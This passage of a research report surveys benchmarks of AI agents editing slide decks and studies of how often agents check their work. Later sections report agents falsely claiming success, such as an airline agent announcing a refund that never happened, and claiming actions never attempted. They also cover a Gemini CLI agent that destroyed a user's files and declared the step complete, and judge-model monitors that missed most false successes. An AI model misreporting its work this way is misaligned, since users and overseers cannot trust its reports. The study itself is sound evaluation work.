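EditPPT did much better than the calculation predicts. With four of its five models, it passed between 86.9% and 89.7% of the slides in requests for 20 slides or more. At a rate of 89%, the calculation predicts that it would complete three or four of these 36 tasks, but it completed between 19 and 21 (52.8% to 58.3%). An agent whose errors were independent would need to get about 97% of slides right to do as well.

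The errors must therefore be concentrated in some of the tasks. Roughly one in nine slides is wrong overall, but more than half of the wide requests came out entirely correct, so nearly all the wrong slides are in the remaining 15 to 17 tasks. If those tasks are about average size, around a quarter of their slides are wrong.

The scores can't distinguish between two possible explanations for this pattern. Some requests may be harder, so that every slide in them is more likely to go wrong, or the agent may make a single mistake early on and repeat it. One request asks for a transition on each of 30 slides, with no two neighbouring slides using the same one. EditPPT's planner split this into 30 separate jobs, each with an instruction to differ from its neighbours, but the specialist working on a slide can't see which transitions the neighbouring slides received. With gpt-6-sol, the first slide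 got random bars and the other 29 got checkerboard. With gpt-6-luna, all 30 got the same fade. With Qwen3.8-27B, the planner decided in advance to alternate two effects, and every slide passed.

Claude Code's damage was also uneven. It both changed an acceptable shape and damaged something on 49 slides, most of them from four body-font tasks.

Because errors cluster, spot checks are more useful than the slide-level figure suggests. In the badge task, where EditPPT missed 4 of 18 slides, a user who opened five slides at random would have had a 77% chance of seeing at least one missed badge. If EditPPT had missed only one, the chance would have been 28%. A clean sample still can't rule out an isolated error, which is enough to spoil a deck.

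### Editing through the screen

The agents in DeckEdit-Bench edit a deck with code or through PowerPoint's programming interface. *PPT-EVAL* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that click and type in the web version of PowerPoint. Each task starts with a fresh copy of a deck open in a browser, and the agent can take up to 30 steps.

There are 120 tasks on 12 decks from the Internet Archive, which have 404 slides in total and cover subjects from accounting to aircraft. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the decks and proposed 471 tasks, then six people selected ten per deck and rewrote them where necessary. The tasks range from easy ones, such as centring the title on slide 4, to hard ones, such as replacing the diagram on slide 11 with a simpler flowchart of how a browser communicates with a web server.

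Each task has its own list of checks, arranged as a tree. Critical checks cover what the user asked for. Secondary checks cover matters such as consistent style and unnecessary changes elsewhere in the deck. Where a branch has both kinds, its score is

c − 0.3 × (1 − n)

where c is the average score on the critical checks and n the average on the secondary ones, with zero as the minimum. Suppose an agent adds the requested box in the right place, so that c is 1, but also alters another slide and so fails one of two secondary checks. It gets 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. Only a score of exactly 1 counts as a success, so this task would count as a failure even though most of the work is there.

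| Who did the task | All tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 88% | 78% | 68% | 0.90 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 62% | 80% | 63% | 30% | 0.81 |
| Opus 4.5 through the screen | 45% | 56% | 38% | 35% | 0.57 |
| Sonnet 4 through the screen | 42% | 55% | 42% | 17% | 0.53 |
| OpenAI's computer-use-preview through the screen | 38% | 47% | 35% | 20% | 0.49 |

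The first four columns give success rates, and all results are averages over three runs. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 45% of the tasks when working through the screen. The step limit probably explains some of its failures, because a run that stops halfway counts as a failure, just as a wrong edit does. It took 21 steps on average and 25.5 on hard tasks, so some attempts must have come close to the limit or reached it. The models are from 2025, so their scores are of limited use for judging current ones.

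Claude Code with the same model and Anthropic's PPTX skill did considerably better overall. Gandhi and colleagues list tasks it struggled with but at least one screen agent completed, including adding a SmartArt diagram, applying a different design theme and linking a word to slide 1. PowerPoint's menus include these features, but the programming tools support them unevenly. On hard tasks, Claude Code scored five points lower than Opus 4.5 working through the screen, but there are only 30 such tasks, so the gap is one or two tasks.

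The five human volunteers in the comparison failed one task in five. Their backgrounds ranged from marketing to software engineering and their PowerPoint skills varied, so their results don't show how well an expert would do. The scoring may also have marked some of their successes as failures. To test the checks, Gandhi and colleagues had their annotators produce decks for 30 tasks at different levels of completion. The checks gave full marks to 89% of the decks that the annotators considered perfect. In some of the others, the annotators had accidentally changed the wrong slide and still expected a perfect score.

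People's 20% failure rate is a useful baseline for the 45% and 62%. DeckEdit-Bench has no human baseline, so we don't know how many of its 183 tasks a careful person would complete under its rules.

### Average scores that hide the number of wrong decks

PPTArena, the benchmark by Ofengenden and colleagues, has 100 cases with more than 1,300 edits. The 2026 version covers 16 kinds of edit, including charts, animations, master slides and accessibility. In one case, slide 2 holds text boxes with the speaker notes for the other slides. The agent has to understand the comics on those slides to match each text to the right one, move it into that slide's notes, and then delete slide 2. Ofengenden and colleagues report 2,125 slides in total, while Kim and colleagues counted 999 in the source decks available for download.

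Each case comes with a finished deck for comparison and a detailed list of requirements, which a model drafts and a person checks. One judge model uses the differences between the files to rate how well the agent followed the request, from 0 to 5. Another uses images of the slides to rate their visual quality on the same scale. The scores below come from the 2026 version, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge.

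| Agent | Cases | Following the request | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPTPilot | 100 | 2.45 | 2.74 |
| ChatGPT | 100 | 1.97 | 2.03 |
| Gemini CLI | 100 | 1.92 | 2.15 |
| PPTPilot | 25 | 2.04 | 2.60 |
| ChatGPT Agent | 25 | 1.44 | 1.32 |
| MiniMax Agent | 25 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

To limit costs, Ofengenden and colleagues ran some commercial agents on only 25 cases: the 20 on which PPTPilot and ChatGPT had done worst, plus five for variety. The lower half of the table therefore shows results on mostly difficult requests. PPTPilot still leads there, even though this selection puts it at a disadvantage. Like Kim and colleagues, Ofengenden and colleagues built the agent that leads their own benchmark.

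Two other systems, PPTAgent and Paper2Poster, scored zero on everything. They are designed to generate slides, and their output had little in common with the original deck. They preserved less of the original than any other system in the three benchmarks, though a user would notice this at once.

An average of 2.45 out of 5 is poor, but it doesn't show how many of the 100 decks were wrong. The same average could come from about half the decks being perfect and the rest worthless, or from every deck being mediocre. Scores also vary with the judge. In the 2025 version, where GPT-5 was the judge, Gemini CLI got 1.21 for following the request. PPTArena is therefore better suited to comparing agents than to estimating how often an edit fails.

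Published success rates also need careful reading. GPT-5 succeeded on 92% of tasks when Ofengenden and colleagues ran it on PPTC-R, an older benchmark of short edits that mostly concern one slide. The Talk to Your Slides agent has a success rate of 96.8% on the benchmark published with it, but it averages only 2.21 for following the request, compared with 4.05 for PPTPilot, so a "success" there can hardly mean that the edit was right. Talk to Your Slides completed about a third of its tasks on DeckEdit-Bench, where the rules were stricter and the agent used a different model.

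### Errors that build up over many edits

Each task in DeckEdit-Bench and PPT-Eval starts from a clean copy of the deck, but real documents go through many edits, and errors can accumulate. DELEGATE-52, a document-editing benchmark from April 2026, measures this accumulation with round trips, in which a model is told to change a document and then to reverse the change. If it does both correctly, the final document matches the original, so the original serves as the answer key and nobody has to write one for each edit.

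After 20 interactions, even the best models had lost about 25% of the content. Most of this loss came from rare, severe errors rather than a steady loss of about 1.4% per interaction. A document could come through several edits unharmed and then lose a large part of its content in one, so checking only the first few results would give little protection against later damage.

Giving the models basic tools for working on the files did not help. Even if a tool writes an edit exactly as the model specified it, any passage the model left out will still be missing.

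DELEGATE-52 describes its method as a stress test, and the 25% should be read as a stress-test result. People seldom ask for a long series of changes and reversals, and they often correct a mistake when they see it, which stops it from carrying over into the next edit. The round trip also can't show whether the change or the reversal went wrong, because both can leave the same kind of damage. The figures don't transfer directly to slides, because an agent that changes a font through a tool leaves the wording alone, while a model that rewrites a whole document has to reproduce every sentence it was supposed to keep.

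## Do agents reread or look at their work before they finish?

The basic agent loop can end without any check, so it matters what triggers one. The model may reread the deck unprompted, or its instructions may tell it to, though it can still fail to follow them. Or the surrounding program may run the check after every edit, whatever the model does.

EditPPT runs its comparison and validator after each attempt at part of a request, and the specialist that made the edit cannot skip this step. If each slide of the body-font request is one job, the program makes at least 22 comparisons, and up to 66 if every slide uses all three attempts allowed. PPTPilot has a similar loop, in which a second model compares the edited deck with the request and sends back corrections. The person running the system, not the model, decides whether to turn this loop on.

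A forced check covers only what its designers built it to check. EditPPT also has a validator that looks at rendered slides, but Kim and colleagues turned it off in all their benchmark runs, so the system reread the slides it edited but never looked at them. The forced check also did not help in the badge task, where the system accepted an empty answer from the specialist on four slides.

Most agents that edit files for ordinary users depend on instructions instead, and two large vendors have published theirs.

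### What Anthropic tells its agent to check

Anthropic's *pptx* skill, which covers presentations, requires a set of checks at the end of the job. A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when a task calls for it. Anthropic wrote this one and others for handling documents in its consumer apps, and the developer Simon Willison obtained them in October 2025 by asking Claude for a zip file of its skills folder.

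The agent first converts the deck to plain text and looks for missing content, typos and text in the wrong order. If the deck came from a template, the agent also searches for leftover placeholders such as "lorem ipsum" and must remove any it finds before declaring success.

The agent then runs a validation script that checks the file itself for faults. Anthropic explains that one slide-writing library can produce charts that PowerPoint won't open, even though python-pptx opens the deck and LibreOffice renders it. For an edited deck, the agent also gives the script the original file so the script can ignore certain errors that were already there.

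Finally, the agent converts each slide to an image and inspects every image. Anthropic lists the defects to look for, starting with text that overflows or is cut off, and defines some by measurement, such as gaps of less than 0.3 inches between elements. According to the file, the agent needs full-resolution images for this inspection, not just a sheet of thumbnails.

The checks have changed over time. In another copy of Anthropic's *pptx*, apparently an older one, they began with "Assume there are problems. Your job is to find them." Under these instructions, an agent that found no problems on its first inspection had not looked hard enough. The agent also had to give the images to subagents, which are separate model runs with their own conversations, even for a deck of two or three slides. Anthropic's reason was that an agent that has been looking at its own code sees what it expects to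 see.

The apparently newer version repeats that reason but makes the subagent optional. It also instructs the agent to fix what it finds, "re-render only the slides you changed, and stop", whereas the older wording gave an agent with a good deck no clear point at which to finish. But "the slides you changed" can be hard to identify. Anthropic warns elsewhere in the file that a duplicated slide shares its chart with the original, so editing the chart on one changes the other. If slide 9 is a duplicate of slide 8, an agent that edits the chart on slide 9 and re-renders only that slide won't see the change to slide 8.

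### What OpenAI tells its agent to check

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, comes with a slides skill. According to OpenAI's *Slides*, the agent should work in a separate folder and copy the finished files to their destination only after rendering and validation have passed. The skill includes scripts that turn each slide into an image, arrange the images on one sheet for quick scanning, check for content that runs past the slide's edge, and report missing or substituted fonts.

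The rule about copying files is only an instruction, so the agent can run the copy command without having run any of the scripts. A program that enforced the rule would prevent this.

OpenAI's guide *Generate slide decks* advises Codex users to ask for checks before Codex hands back a deck, especially if the slides are dense or the margins are tight. Its sample prompt tells Codex to render the slides, review them and fix layout problems before delivery. This suggests OpenAI doesn't expect Codex to run the checks every time without being asked.

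Both vendors place the checks near the end of the job. *PowerPoint Presentation Editing*, a Codex skill published by an individual user, instead tells the agent to make one small change at a time. After each change, the agent compares the file's images and other media with the previous version's, stops if any differ, and renders the changed slide again. This makes it clear which edit caused any damage. For the body-font request, though, it could mean 22 rounds of editing and checking, and a user in a hurry might reasonably prefer one check at the end.

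### What these checks would find in the body-font request

The table uses the earlier example of an agent that misses four of the 22 slides and restyles the header on slide 7. Anthropic requires the first three checks. OpenAI's skill also uses slide images and adds the last two checks.

| Check | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Words lost or moved during the edit | The four missed slides and the header, because plain text has no fonts |
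| File validator | A deck that PowerPoint would refuse to open | Any wrong font in a valid file |
| Image of every slide | Overflow, overlap, or a visibly different typeface | A typeface that looks much like Times New Roman |
| Test for content beyond the slide's edge | A text box that runs off the slide | Text that spills out of its box but stays on the slide |
| Font report | A font that LibreOffice lacks | Old body text in a font that LibreOffice has |

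An agent could run all five checks and still leave both mistakes in the deck. To find them, it would have to read back the fonts and compare the deck with an earlier copy. The five checks look for faults that would be wrong in any presentation, so they suit a newly generated deck better than an edited one. The validation script does receive the original deck, but it uses it to ignore errors that were already in the file, not to look for unrequested changes.

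Claude Code had the PPTX skill when it made this kind of mistake in DeckEdit-Bench. The scoring program checked only the files, so its scores can't show whether the agent skipped the visual inspection or looked at the slides and missed the mistake.

Published instructions also may not match what a product does. ghtrends, in *The canonical answer to “what is a skill”*, reports a disclaimer in Anthropic's repository that Claude's behaviour may differ from what the skill files show. Anthropic's *The Complete Guide to Building Skill for Claude* recommends quality checklists to anyone writing a skill that produces documents, so the company evidently considers final checks good practice in general. To find out whether an agent follows such a checklist, someone has to examine a trace, the record of its tool calls and their results.

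### ChatGPT Agent's long verification loops

Ofengenden and colleagues observed that ChatGPT Agent, which works through a simulated desktop and a terminal, often went into long loops of checking its work while editing decks. It took 4 to 30 minutes per task and sometimes reached the time limit. PPTPilot took 1.5 minutes for a single pass and 3 minutes with up to three rounds of checking and correction.

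These times are evidence that agents check their work at least sometimes, but they don't measure how much. Operating a desktop is slow in itself, and each system ran in its own environment, so not all of the difference comes from checking. It is also unclear whether the model kept checking without being told to or was following instructions from OpenAI. Despite the extra time, ChatGPT Agent did not outperform PPTPilot on the 25 cases that both attempted.

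An agent that checks its work for too long can fail by running out of time. Ofengenden and colleagues count a run as a timeout if it produces no valid deck within the limit. An agent may therefore make every requested change but deliver nothing because it kept inspecting the slides, which would leave the user worse off than a deck with one misplaced label would.

DeckEdit-Bench, PPTArena and PPT-Eval all grade the finished deck. An agent that gets an edit right the first time receives the same score as one that finds and fixes a mistake, so the scores don't show how often agents check their work.

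Counting the checks in a trace can also mislead. Suppose an agent changes the font on 22 slides, renders all of them, notices an overflow on slide 9, shrinks the text there and stops. The trace contains 22 inspections, but none covers the last edit, so the agent has not checked whether the smaller text is readable. A useful count would record whether the agent inspected each changed slide after its last edit to that slide, and whether the inspection covered the property the user wanted changed. A screenshot taken after a font change may meet only the first condition.

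### Gemini CLI checks the wrong folder

An incident from July 2025 shows how much can depend on what an agent inspects. It involved files on a computer, not slides. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's agent for the command line. He asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the contents into a new subfolder. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) describes what followed, based on Gupta's own analysis, and Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, gives the sequence after reading the transcript:

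1. The agent ran a command to create the new folder. The command failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked.
2. The agent moved the files one by one to the folder that didn't exist. In this situation, according to Gupta, the Windows move command renames the file instead. Every file received the same name and overwrote the one before it, until only the last was left.
3. The agent listed the contents of the original folder, saw no files and declared this stage of the work complete.

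When Gupta couldn't find the new folder, he asked the agent to undo the changes. It then tried to recover the files from that folder, which had never existed.

According to Gupta, this happened because the agent never read the disk after the first command to confirm that the folder existed. Checking would have taken one more command, and all the files were still intact at that point.

The agent did check the source folder at step 3, but not the destination. The source folder would have been empty whether the move had succeeded or had lost nearly all the files, so finding it empty couldn't show which had happened.

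An agent could make the same mistake in a deck. In PPTArena's speaker-notes case, the last step is to delete slide 2, and the agent could stop after confirming that the slide is gone. But the slide would be gone even if the notes had never reached the other slides. It is safer to read the notes on each receiving slide before deleting slide 2.

The account of the Gemini incident comes mainly from the user, and the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* labels the central claims as reported or alleged. Vanlightly's reading of the transcript supports the reported sequence of commands. A single incident with an agent from 2025 can show how this kind of error develops, but not how common it is.

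### Why an agent might stop without checking

Checking uses up steps. On PPT-Eval's hard tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had an average of four or five of its 30 steps left for a final check, enough to revisit one slide but far too few to revisit 22. An agent with so few steps left has to choose between checking finished slides and working on unfinished ones.

Rereading also adds text to the conversation, which costs money and takes up room the model may need for the rest of the task. The amount depends heavily on the format. Across 570 slides of DeckEdit-Bench, Kim and colleagues' parser produced descriptions with 72.4% fewer tokens, the units in which models process text, than the raw XML. An agent that rereads the XML therefore takes in about 3.6 times as many tokens to inspect the same slides. Reading back only the fonts would add much less text than either, but the agent would miss a box that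 had moved.

Sometimes the agent cannot look at its slides because it has python-pptx but no software to render them. In *Teaching AI to see its own slides*, sirile (2026) reports that text overflowed, shapes overlapped and colours clashed, with no error to prompt a correction. sirile solved the problem by building a loop in which the agent renders the slides, looks at them and fixes what is wrong.

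A tool's reply can also suggest that a check is unnecessary or has already happened. The PowerPoint skill from Nous Research for its Hermes agent includes a script that renders slides as images. If the rendering software is missing, the script reports that it rendered nothing but still ends with exit code 0, which conventionally means success. This is reasonable because the agent can still read and edit decks without the renderer, but an agent that looks only at the exit code will believe it has new images to inspect. If the folder still holds images from an earlier render, the agent may inspect those and approve the slides without seeing its edits. Anthropic's instructions guard against this by having the agent delete the old images before it makes new ones.

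## How often do agents claim success when the task has failed?

An agent that stops without checking its work still writes a closing message, and the user may read only that message. The slide benchmarks grade only the file, so they don't measure how often an agent claims success after a failed edit. Researchers have measured this in other kinds of work, mainly customer service, everyday tasks in personal apps, and programming.

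*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), a workshop paper, gives the most detailed count. It compares what agents reported with what they had done to the system they were working on. In the customer-service runs, agents claimed success in about 36% of the runs that failed. These false claims made up about 6% of all runs, because most runs succeeded.

### Failed refunds and bookings

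The customer-service runs come from tau2-bench, which simulates an airline, a shop and a telephone company. One model plays the customer, and the agent uses tools to look up and change records. When the conversation ends, a program compares the final records with the expected ones. Advani took 9,876 runs from the benchmark's public leaderboard. They cover eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which their developers have since replaced.

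The final state was wrong in 1,730 runs. Advani classed 616 of them as false successes, 753 as honest failures and 361 as ambiguous. In one false success, an airline agent told the customer that a refund of $686 had gone to their card, but the database had no record of it.

| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | False successes among failures | False successes among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
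| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 6% |

The telecom runs pull the total down a long way. In the other two domains, nearly half of the failures and about a tenth of all runs ended in a false success. (Advani gives slightly different ranges for these two domains elsewhere in the paper, the widest being 44% to 52% of failures.)

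A customer wants to know how often a claim of success is wrong, which neither percentage measures exactly. If every successful run ended with a claim of success, about 7% of all such claims were false overall, and about 12% in airline and retail.

GPT-5.2 claimed success after 13% of its failures, the two Claude models after 30 to 35%, the Gemini models and GLM-5 after 40 to 50%, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking after 79%. A model with a low share can still mislead more customers than another if it fails more often. The shares also depend on the mix of domains, because a model that failed mostly on telecom tasks would have a lower share than one that failed mostly on refunds.

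Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it replies. In the transcripts Advani read, the model reasoned that its action should have worked, then moved on to telling the customer without checking the records again. Even long reasoning therefore doesn't replace reading the records after a change. This is one model on one benchmark, so it doesn't show that reasoning makes false reports more common.

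### How Advani identified a false success

To classify the 1,730 failed conversations without reading them all, Advani wrote two lists of word patterns and ran them over the agent's last message in each. The first list contains phrases that claim completion, such as "successfully", "has been" and "all set". The second contains phrases that admit failure or hand the customer over, such as "I cannot", "transferring you to a human" and "shall I proceed". A failed run counts as a false success if its last message matches only the first list, as an honest failure if it matches only the second, and as ambiguous if it matches both or neither.

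This method never checks whether the agent did what it claimed. Suppose a customer asks for a new seat and an extra bag, and the agent changes the seat, forgets the bag and writes "Your seat has been changed." The run fails and the message matches the first list, so the method counts it as a false success, even though the message is true. The patterns are also loose enough that "It has been a pleasure to help you" would match the first list.

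To test the labels, Advani had a human reader classify 200 failed runs, 100 that the patterns had labelled false successes and 100 they had labelled honest failures. The reader agreed with 92 of the false-success labels and 91 of the honest-failure labels. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. In 11 of the 17 disagreements, the reader found the message ambiguous, usually because it mixed a claim with a hedge.

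The labels are therefore good enough for a rough rate. The 361 ambiguous runs, which the hand check left out, add more uncertainty than the mislabelled ones. If all of them were false successes, false successes would rise from 36% to 56% of failures and from 6% to 10% of all runs.

### Why did telecom agents so rarely claim success?

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records. In the telecom tasks, which include troubleshooting a device, the simulated customer can also act on the system and see its state. Advani suggests that this access reduces false success. This is plausible because a customer whose phone still has no signal can say so before the agent closes the conversation.

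Chance can't explain the gap between the airline and telecom rates. At the airline rate, the 442 telecom failures would have included about 200 false successes, but there were 15. The word patterns mostly cover refunds, orders and reservations, so they might miss a claim that a phone now works, but this can't explain the whole gap either. A missed claim would normally be classed as ambiguous, and only 18% of the telecom failures were. Counting all of those as false successes would raise the telecom rate from 3% to 21%, still less than half the airline rate.

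Other differences between the domains could have the same effect, however. When nothing works in a troubleshooting session, the obvious last step is to pass the customer to a human technician, which the patterns count as an honest failure. An agent that sends a refund to the wrong booking has no similar cue to hand the customer over, because nothing in the conversation suggests a mistake. Telecom agents also failed only half as often as the others, so the tasks they did fail may be unusual.

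One domain of this type isn't enough to separate these explanations, and Advani treats the result as an observation that needs more study. Advani is less careful in the paper's list of limitations, which suggests that any benchmark with independent verification will suppress false success. A fair test would give agents the same tasks twice, changing only whether the customer can see the records.

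The comparison is even weaker for slides, because users usually open the deck after the agent has finished, whereas the telecom customer could object while the agent was still working.

### Three in four on an older benchmark

Advani's other set of runs comes from AppWorld, where agents do errands in simulated email, payment, music, shopping and other apps. These agents write code or call functions, so they work more like a deck-editing agent than agents that chat with customers do. When an agent finishes, it can record a status of success or fail, and separate tests check whether the apps are in the right state. A false success is a recorded success on a task that failed the tests, so identifying one doesn't require word patterns.

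Of 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, 1,425 (76%) had the status "success". The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder. They all predate 2025 and failed most of the tasks, so the figure is weak evidence of how current models would do.

It also depends on which runs Advani counted. AppWorld's published results cover four agent designs, and two of those recorded success every time they recorded anything, whether or not the task had worked. Advani left them out because a status that never varies can't be a judgement of the work. The sample also omits runs that stopped without recording a status. Advani's counts make it possible to work out the share in other ways for the two remaining designs:

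| Runs in the denominator | Number | False successes |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs with a status | 1,879 | 76% |
| Failed runs, including those that stopped without a status | 2,921 | 49% |
| All runs | 3,510 | 41% |
| Runs that recorded a success | 2,014 | 71% |

The last row is the bleakest for a user. When one of these agents reported success, it was wrong about seven times in ten.

Agents falsely reported success in 88% of their failures on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely reported success had made 23 calls on average, while those that admitted failure had made 37. Many of the agents that falsely reported success had looked up information, changed nothing and declared the job done. The rate also varied by app, from 65% for shopping on Amazon to 94.5% for Spotify. Advani's explanation is that an Amazon task requires an order or a payment,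 and it is hard to overlook that one is missing, while the Spotify tasks consist largely of reading.

Because two of the designs always recorded success, it is unclear whether a success status in the others expresses a judgement or is just the way an agent ends a run. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) has the same problem with embodied agents, which move around and handle objects. Many of their false reports of success came when the agent had made no progress, and few or none came when it was more than three-quarters of the way through a task. The agent may have misjudged the situation or used the report as a default exit, and the test doesn't show which. Some models also failed to report success when they had achieved it. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but never reported it in 201 of them, mostly because it kept moving around.

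The pattern seen in embodied agents probably won't hold for slide decks. On the typical wrong slide in DeckEdit-Bench, the agent had made part of the requested change. An agent that has finished 18 of 22 slides has far more reason to believe it is done than one that hasn't started.

### Claims with no action behind them

An agent can also report an action without having attempted it. *Empty Commitments* (2026) tested assistants with requests such as setting a reminder. The assistants had no tools and weren't told this. Across four models, 8.7% of the replies claimed an action that had never happened, and another 37.2% promised something the assistant couldn't do.

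Giving the assistants one real tool reduced the total number of bad replies, but not every kind of false claim. With a memory tool available, the assistants claimed in 10.4% of replies to have saved a preference when they had made no call to save it. Having a real tool makes this claim more believable to the user, and perhaps to the model.

These percentages are shares of all replies, so they should be compared with Advani's 6%, not the 36%. The requests were also chosen to invite a promise. This is the easiest kind of false success to catch, because the log contains no matching call. If EditPPT had written after the badge task that all 18 badges had the new colour, counting the calls per slide would have revealed the four it never edited.

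### Model judges missed most false successes

Companies often monitor agents by using a second model to assess from the transcript whether the task succeeded. Advani tested this on 295 of the tau2-bench runs with five judge models. Each judge produced a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and a confidence level for that verdict. Advani converted these into a suspicion score, so "completed, 90% confident" became 0.1.

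The measure of quality is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is easiest to understand as a guessing game. Pick one false success and one real success at random, and compare the suspicion scores *s* that the judge gave them:

AUROC = P(*s*_false > *s*_real) + ½ P(*s*_false = *s*_real)

A judge that always gives the false success the higher score gets 1, and one that guesses gets 0.5.

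| Judge | Whole transcript | Closing message removed | Full task specification added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | not tested |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 | not tested |

The best result was 0.64. No judge scored above 0.65 when given a checklist, an instruction to go through the conversation step by step, or a warning that agents sometimes claim work they haven't done. The specification in the last column lists the actions the agent should have taken, which is more than the agent knew.

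Advani attributes the judges' mistakes to the agent's closing message. In 70% to 82% of pairs, the judges gave a higher suspicion score to a run in which the agent admitted failure than to one in which it falsely claimed success. Both runs had failed, so judges that based their scores on whether the task had succeeded would have scored them about equally.

The table suggests that confident wording can't be the whole explanation, because removing the closing message helped Sonnet 4.5 and o3-mini only a little, made almost no difference to Llama and slightly hurt DeepSeek-R1. The judges also seem to have had trouble noticing from the tool calls that something was missing or wrong. If an agent cancels the wrong one of two bookings, for example, every call goes through and every reply looks normal, so the judge has to work out from the conversation which booking the customer meant.

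The judges did no better on AppWorld, where the best AUROC was 0.54, but this is weak evidence that they judge poorly. Advani gave them 100 false successes and 100 honest failures and asked whether the agent had completed its task. The agent had failed in all 200 cases, so a perfect judge would have given every run the same score, which yields an AUROC of 0.5.

Several of these judges are old models, and newer ones may do better. Judging from a transcript is also harder than using a validator to compare the file before and after the edit, because the judge has to infer the file's final state from the conversation.

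### Counting words works better, within limits

A much simpler program did better on tau2-bench. It counts words and pairs of adjacent words, gives extra weight to those that are common in one transcript and rare in the others, and learns from labelled examples which of them are associated with false success. Two versions reached AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.85 on tasks not seen in training. A fine-tuned neural network with 184 million parameters reached 0.83. The simple program takes about a millisecond per run, while a call to a judge model takes about four seconds.

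The program doesn't check any records, so it must be relying on patterns in what agents say and do that tend to accompany failure. Its AUROC reached 0.94 when training and test runs included the same tasks, probably because it had learned which tasks agents tend to get wrong.

Advani proposes using the program to choose runs for human review. A reviewer who looked at the 10% of runs with the highest scores would see 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge. Half of the runs the program flags would be false alarms.

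That comparison somewhat overstates the program's advantage. The accuracy figures published alongside it imply that nearly half the runs the judge checked were false successes, so even a perfect judge could have found only about a fifth of them by flagging 10% of runs. A rough conversion to the program's own mix of runs raises the judge's 13% to about 16%, which still leaves a wide gap. The program's 72% is also too high for an AUROC of 0.83. It fits an AUROC of about 0.9, so the figure probably comes from the easier test with familiar tasks, and a company with new tasks should expect a lower one.

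On AppWorld, a similar program that used only the sequence of calls reached 0.95, but apparently at separating false successes from honest failures, since the sizes of its test sets add up to the 1,879 failed runs. A monitor doesn't need to do this, because the agent's own status already separates the two. The 0.95 doesn't measure how well the program does the harder task of finding failures among the runs that the agent reports as successful.

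The classifiers also transfer poorly between domains. The table gives the AUROC of the simplest version, logistic regression, when Advani trained it on one domain (airline or retail) and tested it on the other.

| Labelled examples of each kind from the new domain | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 50 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.83 |

Changing the model lowered the classifiers' scores less than changing the domain did. Classifiers averaged about 0.9 on a model left out of training, though the tasks were familiar. One trained on runs from 2024 and tested on the newer runs scored 0.73.

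Deck-editing sessions have little in common with airline or retail conversations, which are much like each other, so anyone who wanted such a classifier for slides would have to train it from scratch on labelled sessions. To get 100 false successes, they would first have to check many edited decks against the requests, and a program that can do that is already a better monitor than the classifier.

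### What OpenAI and Anthropic report about their own models

Developers have begun to publish their own tests of whether agents overstate their work, nearly all of them on programming. The latest results are much better than those from earlier in 2026.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report, describes a test of "coding deception" that counts final messages that mislead the user about completed actions, access to tools, verification or work still running in the background. With both models at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misled the user four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. On a slightly revised version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol misled the user nearly eight times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Sol.

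OpenAI chose the tasks because they tend to provoke dishonest answers, and it warns that the rates won't match those in ordinary use. It also left out the standard instructions against this behaviour that its products include. The ratios between models are therefore more useful than the rates, and they show an improvement but not how many false reports a user will get.

In another of OpenAI's tests, the model gets a question that calls for a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. The test counts the answers that don't mention this. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention the missing tool 77.8% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 1.6%, a ratio of about 49 to one. An earlier version of the card gave a ratio of ten to one for the same two models, so even a small revision of a test can considerably change the measured improvement.

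The closest thing to a rate under ordinary conditions comes from a simulation of OpenAI's internal programming work. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks, had each model write the next turn, and used a monitoring model to flag misbehaviour. The monitor flagged minor problems in 13.6% of tasks for GPT-6 Astra and 19.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI mentions overclaiming success as one of these problems, but the totals include all the others too, so the rate of flagged overclaiming must be lower. The monitor would also miss cases where an agent sincerely believed it had finished, because it relied on the model's reasoning, which would contain nothing suspicious.

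Anthropic has a comparable test, which measures how often models summarize code dishonestly. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports a rate of 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Outsiders can't easily check such figures. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra had "barely any details" about its internal hallucination test and didn't give the number of questions. They were criticizing a different test from the ones above, but all of these tests belong to the companies that sell the models. The models also change quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November.

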